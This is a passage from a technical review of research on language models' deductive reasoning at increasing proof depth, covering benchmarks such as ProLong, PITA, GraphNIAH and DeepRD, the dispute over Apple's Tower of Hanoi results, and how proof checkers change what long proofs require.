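Changing the vocabulary is another way to remove cues without altering the logic. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, M. Roy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several small models on 40,000 problems of depth 0 to 7, all written with ordinary words such as "kind" and "generous". They then tested the models on 300 problems at each depth from 0 to 11, once with ordinary words and once with random strings such as "a#d}".

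They were mainly interested in how models process a problem. In an encoder such as BERT, each word can draw on every other word, while in a decoder, the usual design for chatbots, each word can draw only on the words before it. This is awkward when the rules appear in the wrong order. Flan-T5, another of the models, combines both designs.

With ordinary words, average accuracy fell gradually from 90% to about 50% as depth increased. With random strings, BERT reached chance level at depth 7, Flan-T5 at depth 4 and the decoder Qwen3-1.7B at depth 3. Training had covered all of these depths, so the new words must have caused the failures, rather than the extra steps. The random-string test therefore can't measure extrapolation, because the models were already at chance before the problems went beyond the training depths.

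The evidence that encoders reason better is mixed. On random strings, BERT scored 61% overall and Qwen3-1.7B 53%. On ordinary words, Qwen3-1.7B was slightly more accurate, 73% to 71%, but BERT had the higher AUC, 0.76 to 0.50. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen provable item than to a randomly chosen unprovable one, so 0.50 is chance. A model can have 73% accuracy and an AUC of 0.50 if one label is much more common than the other, so the accuracies may partly reflect the mix of labels. GPT-5 scored 100% with both vocabularies without any fine-tuning, so decoders can succeed at this task if GPT-5 is one, as Roy and colleagues assume.

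### Fewer shortcuts and more layers

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet studied how well networks can answer directly when shortcuts are less useful. They trained the networks from scratch on abstract symbols, so there was no vocabulary to exploit. The training problems came from the random-rules generator, with depths up to 6 and at most 30 different statements. The tests went to depth 12 and included problems from the labels-first generator.

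They made three changes to the training:

- They added the altered copies with opposite labels described earlier.
- They let every symbol in the problem draw on the whole problem, as in an encoder.
- They trained each network both to answer directly and to write out a derivation, and kept the two outputs from seeing each other.

The table shows what the three changes did together in eight-layer models, with up to 30 statements per problem.

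| Eight-layer model | Random-rules, depths 0–6 | Random-rules, depths 7–12 | Labels-first, depths 0–6 | Labels-first, depths 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no changes | 87.9% | 77.1% | 56.8% | 48.2% |
| Direct answer, all changes | 98.4% | 72.9% | 85.7% | 62.7% |
| Written steps, no changes | 95.4% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 64.9% |
| Written steps, all changes | 99.9% | 96.8% | 97.4% | 87.1% |

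For direct answers, the changes raised accuracy by 29 points on problems of familiar depth from the unfamiliar generator. They slightly lowered accuracy on deeper problems from the familiar generator, so some of the original 77.1% may have come from cues. With written steps, accuracy rose at every depth and with both generators.

The altered copies did not help models trained only to answer directly. In three of the four comparisons, adding the copies cut accuracy on random-rules problems within the training depths from around 90% to around 55%. Vompa and Tammet attribute this to the models having depended on the cues and being unable to learn anything else without them. Training the network to write derivations as well gave it something better to learn, and that change alone raised the accuracy of its direct answers on labels-first problems at the training depths by an average of 18.9 points.

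Letting symbols use information from the whole problem added 8.4 points on the same test. This gain is better evidence for Roy and colleagues' idea than their comparison of BERT with Qwen3-1.7B, because those two models also differ in size and original training. But the gain was only 2.8 points at depths 7 to 12.

The next table shows the effect of adding layers to models with all three changes, again on labels-first problems with up to 30 statements.

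| Layers | Direct, depths 0–6 | Written, depths 0–6 | Direct, depths 7–12 | Written, depths 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| 96 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 77.8% | 96.0% |
| 128 | 100% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

On problems no deeper than those in training, adding layers closed the accuracy gap between direct answers and written steps, but it took 48 layers to bring direct answers within one percentage point at every depth from 0 to 6. A transformer can in principle carry out one round of inference per layer, so eight layers should have been enough. Vompa and Tammet say they can't fully explain why more were needed. Extra layers helped only when the network was also trained to write derivations. Without that training, models with 16 and 32 layers did worse than one with eight.

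Vompa and Tammet conclude that written steps remain necessary on problems deeper than those in training. This is clearly right for the smaller models, where written steps lead by more than 20 points, but "necessary" is too strong for the 128-layer model. Its direct answers trail by only five points in the table, and when eight-layer models differed only in their random starting weights, their scores at these depths had a standard deviation of about four points. The 128-layer model's direct answers scored higher than its written steps on random-rules problems with up to 60 statements, 88.9% to 81.0%, though written steps led in the other five comparisons at these depths, by up to 12 points.

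Vompa and Tammet also tried a network that applies one layer eight times, which seems the natural design for a procedure that repeats the same step. On labels-first problems within the training depths, its direct accuracy was 95.9%, compared with 89.1% for a network with eight separate layers. On deeper problems, both scored 63.4%. The repeated layer always ran eight times, so the network could not do more computation on deeper problems.

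Some evidence suggests that the successful models derive intermediate conclusions even when they write nothing. Vompa and Tammet tested whether a model's internal state at each symbol indicated that the corresponding statement was provable. The indication was clearer in models with more layers, for intermediate statements as well as for the query. In an eight-layer model, the answer became readable after about one layer per step when each rule had three conditions, as it would with forward chaining. It became readable sooner when each rule had one condition, as if the model were merging rules. These are correlations, and the model may use a mixture of methods.

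### Written proofs on broad and narrow sets of problems

The advantage of written steps does not hold for every kind of problem. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, tested pretrained language models on PITA, a dataset of over 23 million propositional logic statements. A statement counts as true if it holds whatever its variables stand for, so "if p, then p or q" is true and "if p, then q" is false.

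Each statement comes with a record of a proof search, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The record includes dead ends and the points where the search backs up to try something else. For a false statement, every attempt in the record fails.

Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements with records up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer records. Some models learned to give only the label, while others learned to write the whole record first. Depth in this study is the number of different states the search passes through, including dead ends. Like planted depth, it describes only one route to the answer.

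The dataset has four parts:

- **Full** contains all kinds of statements with up to five symbols.
- **Imply** contains statements built only from "if … then", with up to seven symbols.
- **Or** contains statements of the form "if p, then q₁ or q₂ or q₃ …", which are true exactly when p is on the list.
- **Pigeonhole** is based on the principle that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. Each pigeon may use only some of the holes, and the statement mentions only some of the possible pairs, so it can be false.

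Full and Imply are broad, meaning they contain many different statements of a given size, and their records are mostly short. The other two are narrow, and Pigeonhole is by far the deepest. The title compares the broad sets to a round loaf and the narrow, deep ones to a baguette. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder, using the 7-billion-parameter version for Pigeonhole and the 32-billion-parameter version for the rest. Each average length is the part's published token count divided by its number of statements.

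| Part of PITA | Average length in tokens | Direct answer | Written proof | Written outputs with no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 390 | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| Imply | 1,050 | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Or | 9,000 | 100% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole | 20,000 | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Training on written proofs helps on the broad sets but hurts on the narrow ones, by as much as 50 points on Pigeonhole. Tong and colleagues found the same pattern in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 model families. It also held when they took models that had already learned to write proofs and trained some further on labels alone and others on proofs, with roughly equal amounts of training text.

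The direction of the gaps is more reliable than their size. In Imply, 99% of the training statements are true but only 14% of the longer test statements are, so a direct model that has learned to say "true" will score poorly. When true and false statements count equally, the direct model scores 59% and the models that write proofs score between 67% and 70%, which shrinks the gap from 42 points to about 10. On Pigeonhole, a model that always said "false" would score 87%, more than the direct model did. But the direct model recognized every true statement, and it scores 90.5% when true and false statements count equally.

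A model that answers directly can also use shortcuts on the narrow sets. An Or statement may have a record thousands of tokens long, yet a model can judge it by checking whether one symbol appears in a list. For Pigeonhole, Tong and colleagues made 51,000 statements from only 36 underlying conditions by placing the brackets in every possible way. Brackets affect the length of the search but not whether the statement is true. If versions of the same condition fell on both sides of the median length, a direct model could recognize the condition and repeat its label without deduction. Its high score is therefore poor evidence that it can handle long proofs without writing out the steps.

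### Proofs that never reach an answer

The models that wrote Pigeonhole proofs failed mainly because they didn't finish. Nearly half of their outputs reached the 32,000-token limit without producing a label, and Tong and colleagues counted these as wrong. Of the outputs that did end with a label, about 72% were correct. That is still below the direct model's 83.4%, but it suggests that unfinished proofs account for roughly three-quarters of the accuracy gap.

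A model that writes out a search has to keep track of which options it has already tried. If it loses track, it can keep searching without ever finishing. The length limit may also have cut off some proofs that were correct up to that point. The average Pigeonhole example takes about 20,000 tokens, and the test uses the longer half of the examples. Tong and colleagues point out that the length of such proofs can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons and holes.

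The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, offers another explanation, that long reasoning dilutes the information needed for the answer. The idea comes from their analysis of a much simpler task, in which symbols form several separate chains and a one-layer transformer must decide whether one symbol leads to another. One version of the model answers directly, and the other writes out the whole chain first. As the chain gets longer, each relevant symbol makes up a smaller share of the text. Doubling the network's width lets the direct model handle chains twice as long, but the model that writes out the chain can handle chains only about 1.4 times as long.

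Dilution can't explain the unfinished Pigeonhole proofs, because the analysis assumes that the correct list is already there. Tong and colleagues say that different mechanisms may be involved. The simple task also isn't a full test of longer reasoning, because the model lists the whole chain however far apart the two symbols are, and so writes no more text in testing than in training.

Models often reached a label without a valid proof for it. Tong and colleagues replayed 100 records from each part of PITA in Lean. On Imply, the model gave 59 correct labels, but only 23 came with a correct record that Lean could run from start to finish. It declared 37 statements true and had a valid proof for one of them. On Pigeonhole, it declared 15 statements true and had no valid proof for any of them. On Or, however, all 32 proofs were valid. These checks covered only one 7-billion-parameter model per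 part, but they show that label accuracy on longer problems can greatly overstate how well a model extends its proofs.

### Copied proofs and reasoning learned by trial and error

The PITA models learned by imitation, predicting each next token from a correct record of the tokens before it. In training, they never had to continue from their own mistakes, which they must do when they write a proof. They also had to imitate one search method, including its dead ends, even when a much shorter argument existed.

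Reasoning models usually learn through reinforcement learning instead, where a model writes its own attempts and receives a reward when the final answer is right. It can discover shorter routes and ways to check its work and recover from errors. An attempt that never reaches an answer receives no reward, so training also encourages the model to stop in time. Tong and colleagues caution that their results don't describe such systems. The Pigeonhole result is evidence against training models to copy long searches, and much weaker evidence against written reasoning in general.

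Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee better extrapolation. Vompa and Tammet used two reinforcement learning methods to continue training their best supervised models. GRPO, which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, left accuracy about the same on unfamiliar problems. FlowRL, which aims for a range of rewarded solutions instead of the highest reward, lowered accuracy as depth increased, because the models missed more of the available deductions. Rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as the final answer didn't prevent this. The networks were tiny and had a few rounds of extra training, so the results may not carry over to large models.

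### Choosing the training depths

Shallow training can leave models weak on deep problems, but training only on deep ones can also cause errors. Juran and colleagues tested this with problems whose mandatory steps they had certified. Each problem has three possible answers: the statement follows from the premises, contradicts them, or is "neutral", meaning that the premises settle it neither way. Models trained only on deep proofs answered "neutral" too often, and adding short proofs limited this tendency. One plausible reason is that a model that can't yet follow long proofs has trouble distinguishing a statement that has a long proof from one that has no proof. Short proofs give it examples from which it can learn the difference.

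After Juran and colleagues balanced a label shortcut that came with the deep proofs, certified depth made little difference to training. At a given planted depth, models learned about as much from problems that required all their steps as from problems that didn't. The number of alternative proofs also made little difference. The best training sets mixed depths and kinds of problems. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters did better on unfamiliar benchmarks after training on these mixtures than after training on the same amount of data in the style of FLD×2, mostly because of the variety.

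Answering "neutral" too often can change the shape of a model's depth curve, as overusing any default answer can. Two models that chain rules equally well could therefore produce different curves only because one saw fewer short proofs in training.

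## Tests of current models at increasing depth

Researchers can also test finished models by writing new problems and seeing where accuracy falls. The two newest tests of this kind in deductive logic are ProLong (October 2026) and Islam and colleagues' chain test (November 2026). Most models score near chance beyond depth 10 in ProLong but near perfect at 128 steps in the chain test. Greater ability probably doesn't explain the difference, because all the models in the chain test were small enough to run on a gaming graphics card.

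### Branching proofs and single chains

Al-Negheimish and colleagues illustrate a ProLong problem with a company's access policy. An employee may access a system if the employee has approval for it and has completed security training. Approval requires an authorized system and a verified employee, verification requires a background check, and a background check requires a confirmed identity. Showing that Alice may access the HR portal requires applying all four rules in sequence, so the depth is 4. The actual problems use meaningless letters instead of employees and systems.

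Al-Negheimish and colleagues generated 100 programs for each even depth from 0 to 22 and gave each program one provable and one unprovable query, for 200 items per depth and 2,400 in all. Only one rule can establish each statement, so a solver never has to choose between rules or backtrack. They therefore describe the proofs as simple chains.

This description doesn't show how much work the proofs take. Many rules have several conditions, and each condition may need a rule of its own. Only one branch has to reach the full depth, but the others add a lot of work. The table gives medians for the programs, and the average accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models.

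| Depth | Rules | Statements to establish | Input tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 133 | 99.1% |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 197 | 99.1% |
| 4 | 9 | 21 | 351 | 97.8% |
| 6 | 23 | 57 | 690 | 89.5% |
| 8 | 51 | 119 | 1,329 | 84.3% |
| 10 | 95 | 229 | 2,543 | 69.8% |

By depth 22, the median program has about 2,400 rules and 62,000 tokens, and a proof must establish 5,604 statements.

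All eight models came out between February and April 2026. GPT-5.5 did best. Its accuracy stayed high up to depth 16 and was 67% at depth 20, with a 95% interval of about 60–73%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate through depth 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22.

The per-step accuracy implied by GPT-5.5's 67% score at depth 20 depends on what counts as a step. If the model guesses with even odds whenever it fails to complete a proof, it completes about 34% of the proofs. That implies a per-step accuracy of 95% if each of the 20 levels is a step, or 99.94% if each of the 1,820 rules in a typical program of that depth is a step.

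GPT-5.5 can't have written out every inference, because it averaged fewer than 20,000 output tokens at every depth, which at depth 22 is fewer than four tokens for each statement in the proof. Three of the other models also averaged fewer than 20,000 at every depth. The cap of 64,000 output tokens therefore didn't limit these four models, although Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a higher cap might have helped some of the others.

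A chain of 128 steps is a much smaller problem than its depth suggests, because it takes only 128 rule applications. A typical ProLong proof takes 95 at depth 10 and about 200 at depth 12. The text is also far shorter than ProLong's deepest programs, since most of the models Islam and colleagues tested had to fit the problem and their answer into 8,192, 16,384 or at most 32,768 tokens.

The order of the rules probably matters too. Islam and colleagues' worked example lists them in the order the proof uses them, whereas ProLong shuffles them. Rameshkumar and colleagues found that accuracy fell as chains of links grew longer, but all the models were nearly perfect when the links appeared in the order of the path. A model can follow an ordered list by reading down it, without searching for each next rule.

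### A test that "True" always passes

These differences might be enough to reconcile the two results, but as noted earlier, the chain test also has the more basic problem that its correct answer is always "True".

Seven of the sixteen models are instruction-tuned, meaning they normally give short answers without long reasoning. Islam and colleagues allowed them 128 output tokens, too few to write out 128 inferences, and all seven scored 100% on the longest chains. A transformer could in principle follow such a chain without writing out each step, by merging neighboring links as it reads, but the scores are not evidence that any of the seven did so.

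The other nine are reasoning models with room for several thousand tokens. On the longest chains, a small DeepSeek R1 model based on Llama scored 70%, a 14-billion-parameter R1 model scored 85%, and three others scored 95%. These imperfect scores are better evidence of an attempt to reason than perfect scores, because a model that always replied "True" would have scored 100%. The perfect scores among the reasoning models rest on little data. Islam and colleagues ran 20 trials per length but excluded any that exceeded the context or output limit, which left only three for one version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

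One of two further tests hides a four-step chain among up to 128 irrelevant rules. Most models were still reliable with 32 distractors, but three fell to 80% with 128, and the larger R1 model had already dropped to 65% with 64. As before, the correct answer is always "True".

The last test adds a contradiction to a five-step chain. The rules imply that a statement in the middle of the chain is true, but another premise is that it is false. Islam and colleagues count only "Indeterminate" as correct. Six of the seven instruction-tuned models scored 0%, and the other got one of 320 trials right. The reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

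Islam and colleagues' results can't support their conclusion that contradictions are harder for these models than long chains, because the correct label changes along with the task. Gemma 3 27B scored 100% at every chain length and with every number of distractors, and 0% on every contradiction, which is what a program that always printed "True" would score.

"Indeterminate" is also a debatable answer. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so "True" is defensible, and the prompt didn't tell the models what to do when premises conflict. Islam and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call for balanced labels. Removing one rule from half of the chains would have balanced the labels in the first test, since the final statement would no longer follow in those chains.

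### Giving up and answering "no"

ProLong has equal numbers of provable and unprovable queries at each depth, so a model that always gives the same answer scores only 50%. Many of the models tested still drifted towards giving a single answer. Beyond depth 10, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable", and by depths 16 to 18 they rarely answered anything else. GPT-5.5 showed the same tendency, but less strongly.

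At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. Its accuracy was 47%, close to chance, but it rejected almost every query, whereas random guessing would have accepted about half. The Qwen3.5 models often used up their 82,000 output tokens without reaching an answer, even at depth 10, where the problem takes about 2,500 tokens to state.

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) found the same tendency to answer "no" in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Each problem lists scientific papers with their references, and the model must work out which papers it can reach from a starting paper by following a trail of citations. Tran and Saparov used papers from April 2026 or later so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each problem contains separate clusters of 100 to 250 papers, mixed with unrelated text up to a total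 of 200,000 tokens. Depth is the number of papers on the trail and ranges from 4 to 32.

With three types of question pooled, accuracy fell with depth for all eight models:

- Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83–87% up to depth 16 and 59% at depth 32.
- GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75% at depth 8 and 54% at depth 32. Tran and Saparov didn't run it at depth 4 because of the cost.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71% at depth 4 to 52% at depth 32.
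- GPT-5.6 Luna and three Qwen3.5 models fell from 63–66% at depth 4 to 39–48% at depth 8, then leveled off at 34–42%.

These averages combine yes/no questions (where guessing would score 50%), choices among four papers (25%), and requests to count every paper within reach (almost nothing), so 54% overall is well above chance. On the yes/no questions, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than guessing at depths 16 and 32 because it answered "no" to almost everything, as did GPT-5.6 Luna and the Qwen models.

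Tran and Saparov then showed that some of these models can find trails they would otherwise miss. On the four-way choice, where one paper is always reachable, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 68% and the smallest Qwen model 72%. Adding a fifth option, "none of these", which was never correct, cut their scores to 14% and 15%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. Luna and the Qwen model each chose the new option about 85% of the time and wrote about half as much as before.

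The problems were identical except for the "none" option, so the lower scores can't come from longer chains or an inability to follow them. The two models stopped searching sooner when "none" was available. ProLong always includes "unprovable" as a possible answer, so part of its drop in accuracy on longer chains may have the same cause, though nobody has run this comparison on it.

Asking models for more effort helped only a little. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 38% to 48%, but it wrote eight times as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the smallest Qwen model didn't reliably improve. Tran and Saparov didn't try asking GPT-5.6 Sol for more effort, and none of the tests discussed here include GPT-6.

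### How many real problems are within range

Rameshkumar and colleagues asked how often a model encounters problems as deep as the ones it fails on. Their dataset, DeepRD, has 2,220 examples based on plain chains and on networks with lookaheads from 2 to 800. In one version, the model must write a whole path between two points. In the other, the links become sentences such as "Everyone that is inesam is imuack", and the model only has to give the next step of a proof.

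The DeepRD tests covered two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and two non-reasoning models, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. R1 and o3-mini had scored 96% and 99% on the older NLGraph test. On DeepRD's networks, every model's accuracy eventually fell to zero. The reasoning models lasted longer, with accuracy dropping at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, and earlier if the starting point had many outgoing links. The larger o3 model, which the researchers could afford to run only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, scored 10% with two branches and zero with more.

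Each combination of lookahead and branching has only ten examples, so a model that scores zero could have a true accuracy of up to 28%. The overall decline is still clear because it appears across many combinations.

In the sentence version, accuracy fell sharply at much smaller lookaheads, about 16 to 32. It then settled near 50% with two branches and 25% with four, the rates expected from guessing among the possible next steps.

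Rameshkumar and colleagues compared these limits with real data by measuring lookahead between pairs of points in several large networks. In ogbl-wikikg2, a knowledge graph, and in a pool of 24 other networks, about 99% of pairs have a lookahead of at most 100, the level where the reasoning models start to fail at writing paths.

The margin is much smaller for proofs. In NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, the median length is 16 lines and a quarter have more than 32. Accuracy in the sentence version collapses in this range. The comparison is loose, because a line of a proof isn't a round of search, but it doesn't support the view that nearly all real reasoning is shallow enough for current models to handle.

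The 99% figure for networks is also generous, because it describes pairs of points, not the questions people ask. One of Rameshkumar and colleagues' examples, a question about asteroids, would take 177 steps through a knowledge graph. A real network may also be far too big to put in a prompt, whereas the test supplies a small one made for the question. Branching adds further difficulty, since a quarter of the points in these networks have about seven or more outgoing links, and in some of the networks the number runs into the thousands.

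### One error rate for each model and task

Two benchmarks summarize each model's curve with a single error rate, as p^N does. Ramezanali and colleagues fitted e^(−L/L₀) to results from seqBench's mazes, where L is the number of actions and L₀ is a constant for each model. This is equivalent to p^N, with p = e^(−1/L₀) and N = L. They used 40 problems at each number of actions and ran each problem five times.

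The best model in the main comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an L₀ of 85.7, which corresponds to a per-step accuracy of 98.8% and a 50% horizon of 59 actions. Llama 4 Maverick had an L₀ of 16.7 and a horizon of 12 actions, and the smallest Llama model had an L₀ of 1.6 and a horizon of about one action. Ramezanali and colleagues added GPT-5 shortly before publication and found the same kind of decline.

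An answer is scored as correct only if it matches the best route action for action, so a route with a harmless detour fails, as does one that goes through a wall. Longer routes give a model more chances to make either mistake.

Ramezanali and colleagues also looked at where the first error occurred. A mistake at step 5 was substantially more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one, whereas a constant error rate would make it equally likely in both. They suggest that the models struggle to plan the whole route. Another possible explanation is that longer routes have harder beginnings, for instance because the solver first has to walk away from the goal to fetch a key. Overall accuracy can therefore fit an exponential curve well even when the error rate depends on the problem's length.

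Chapra and colleagues used the same formula in the Complexity Ceiling Benchmark, published in June 2026. It has three tasks, each tested at ten depths from 5 to 50 steps. Each model had 40 trials per task at each depth, for a total of 6,000 trials across all models. In the first task, a model rotates and shifts a three-by-three grid of numbers. In the second, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the third, it tracks alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where each new relationship can imply others.

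| Model | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.929 | 0.987 | 0.863 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.930 | 0.950 | 0.736 |
| DeepSeek | 0.924 | 0.955 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.688 | 0.634 | 0.500 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.634 | 0.767 | 0.500 |

The entries are fitted per-step accuracies. The two values of 0.500 are the lowest the fitting procedure allowed, and mean only that the models got almost nothing right. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, older than the publication date suggests, and Chapra and colleagues had no access to specialized reasoning models. The figures therefore can't be compared directly with those for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6.

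The formula p^N fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy well on the variables task but not on the grid task, although Chapra and colleagues report that it fits without exception. On the variables task, it predicts 94% at 5 steps and 52% at 50, and Claude scored 98% and 55%. On the grid task, the fitted value predicts 48% at 10 steps and 2.5% at 50, but Claude scored 25% and 10%. Its accuracy on the grid task falls faster than predicted at first and then flattens, as it would if some items were much easier than others.

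On the alliances task, Claude's fitted 50% horizon is 4.7 steps, but its accuracy at five steps, the shallowest depth tested, was only 35%. A few correct answers at 25 steps and beyond, where the formula predicts almost none, raise the fitted value, so the true horizon is probably shorter.

The alliances task looks far harder than the others partly because its steps are bigger. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and one new alliance can change many of them. If each step required judging all 45 pairs correctly, a per-step accuracy of 0.863 would mean 99.7% accuracy per pair. By the same reasoning, 0.929 on the grid would mean 99.2% for each of its nine cells, which would make the grid the harder task. This calculation overstates the model's skill because a step rarely affects every pair, but it shows that the three columns are weak evidence of which kind of reasoning is hardest.

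Chapra and colleagues attribute the early collapse on this task to the models' architecture. In one check, they told Claude to restate every agent's beliefs after each of 15 steps, and it still got none of 20 problems right. But its responses averaged only 91 tokens per step, hardly enough to list 45 relationships, so the check may not have tested full restatement. In another check, labeling each agent's position in the output raised accuracy from 0% to 20%, which shouldn't happen if the limit is architectural.

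Llama 3.3 70B's 50% horizon varies so widely across several of these studies that we can learn very little about the model from the figure without knowing the task. The horizon is 28 swaps in the ordering puzzles of *The Deterministic Horizon*, 7 actions in seqBench's mazes, and, in Chapra and colleagues' tests, about 2.6 steps on the variables task and 1.5 on the grid task.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

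The best-known claim that reasoning models' accuracy collapses on problems that need many steps comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested these models on four puzzles. The main one is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

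Shojaee and colleagues ran 25 attempts per puzzle size on models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and allowed Claude and R1 up to 64,000 tokens. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with extended reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves) but began to fail with eight (255 moves), and its accuracy fell to zero with more disks. The other reasoning models' accuracy also collapsed. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less, which the researchers took as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

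Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. The reply's most damaging point is that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. This is impossible with a three-seat boat and six or more pairs, so scores of zero at those sizes don't measure the models' reasoning ability.

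Lawsen also argued that long solutions might not fit within the output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits at 41,000 tokens, but a 13-disk solution takes 82,000 and doesn't. The limit can't explain a collapse around eight disks, where the moves take only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the models failed well before the limit and suggested that they chose to stop early. One model did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

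That may account for some failures, but the original paper also reports wrong moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) summarizes the failures beyond about eight disks as broken rules, repeated states and invalid sequences. Rameshkumar and colleagues found that R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits on DeepRD, though their accuracy collapsed there as well.

Lawsen then asked models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, instead of a list of the 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, although there were too few trials for a precise figure. The program is a textbook exercise, so this shows that the models know the method, not that they can carry it out by hand. Shojaee and colleagues had earlier found that when they put the method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. Both results suggest that the models had difficulty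 executing a known procedure over many moves, rather than discovering it.

A model's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if the error rate per move stays constant, each disk roughly squares the accuracy. A model that scores 90% at one size would score 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% at the next five.

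However, a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results. Claude made its first error after about 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve. As in seqBench, mistakes came earlier when the problem was longer.

The number of moves also doesn't work as a measure of difficulty across puzzles. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in River Crossing. It failed even with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, so the unsolvable versions of River Crossing don't explain the gap. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing solutions are rarer in training data. Lawsen points out that each Hanoi move follows almost mechanically from the last, while other puzzles require search. Neither explanation has been tested.

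Given the reply, the largest River Crossing puzzles no longer count as evidence, and any result beyond 12 disks is hard to interpret. But the models also failed on smaller, solvable puzzles, and supplying the method didn't help. These findings show that reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes when they carried out long procedures without running code, which is a much narrower claim than that their reasoning was an illusion.

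### What a proof checker changes

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. It seems odd that AI can produce such a proof when leading models of the same year lose track of ProLong's programs.

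The main difference is that a checker catches errors before they can spread. Without one, a model with 90% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of getting through about 6.6 steps without an error. If a checker examines each step and the model can try each one up to ten times, all ten attempts fail once in ten billion steps, assuming the attempts are independent. The model would then get through 17 million steps 99.8% of the time.

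The timing of the check matters as much as the number of attempts. Shojaee and colleagues also counted a puzzle as solved if any of several complete attempts was correct, but the models still failed on the hardest puzzles. A model with 99% accuracy per move would solve the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, without an error about once in 29,000 attempts. If a checker stopped the model at each wrong move and let it retry, it would need only about ten extra tries in total.

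Real proofs are less orderly than this calculation. A model that lacks the right idea may fail the same step every time, and a checker accepts a valid step even if it leads nowhere, so someone or something else has to choose the direction. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that Alpöge guided the approach for part of the work.

The proof's length doesn't measure its depth either. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) confirmed a later version with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Lean proofs also consist of separate results that later ones can cite, so whoever writes the next part needs only the statement of an earlier result, not its proof. In ProLong, by contrast, a model gets one attempt, without tools, and has to keep track of everything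 itself.

A checker such as Lean or a Prolog interpreter would also find no faulty step to reject when a model wrongly answers "unprovable", because that answer comes without a proof. The system around the model would have to require evidence for that answer too, such as the name of the missing fact.

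## Experiments that separate depth from what grows with it

A typical ProLong program of depth 2 has nine facts and about 200 tokens of text. One of depth 22 has 6,381 facts and 62,000 tokens. When a model handles the small program and fails on the large one, the longer chain of inference may be to blame, but several other things grew along with it. In most reasoning tests, deeper problems differ from shallow ones in some or all of these ways:

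- The text is longer, so the model has more to search through for each rule or fact.
- The proof needs more premises. A broad proof can need many premises at a small depth, but the two usually grow together.
- The wording is harder, because a long proof is more likely to contain an awkward kind of sentence.
- The model has to write more, which brings it closer to its output limit and leaves it more of its own text to read back.
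- There are more wrong turns, so the model has to find the path as well as follow it.

Researchers have tried to hold these things constant, with varying success.

### Sorting existing benchmarks by estimated depth

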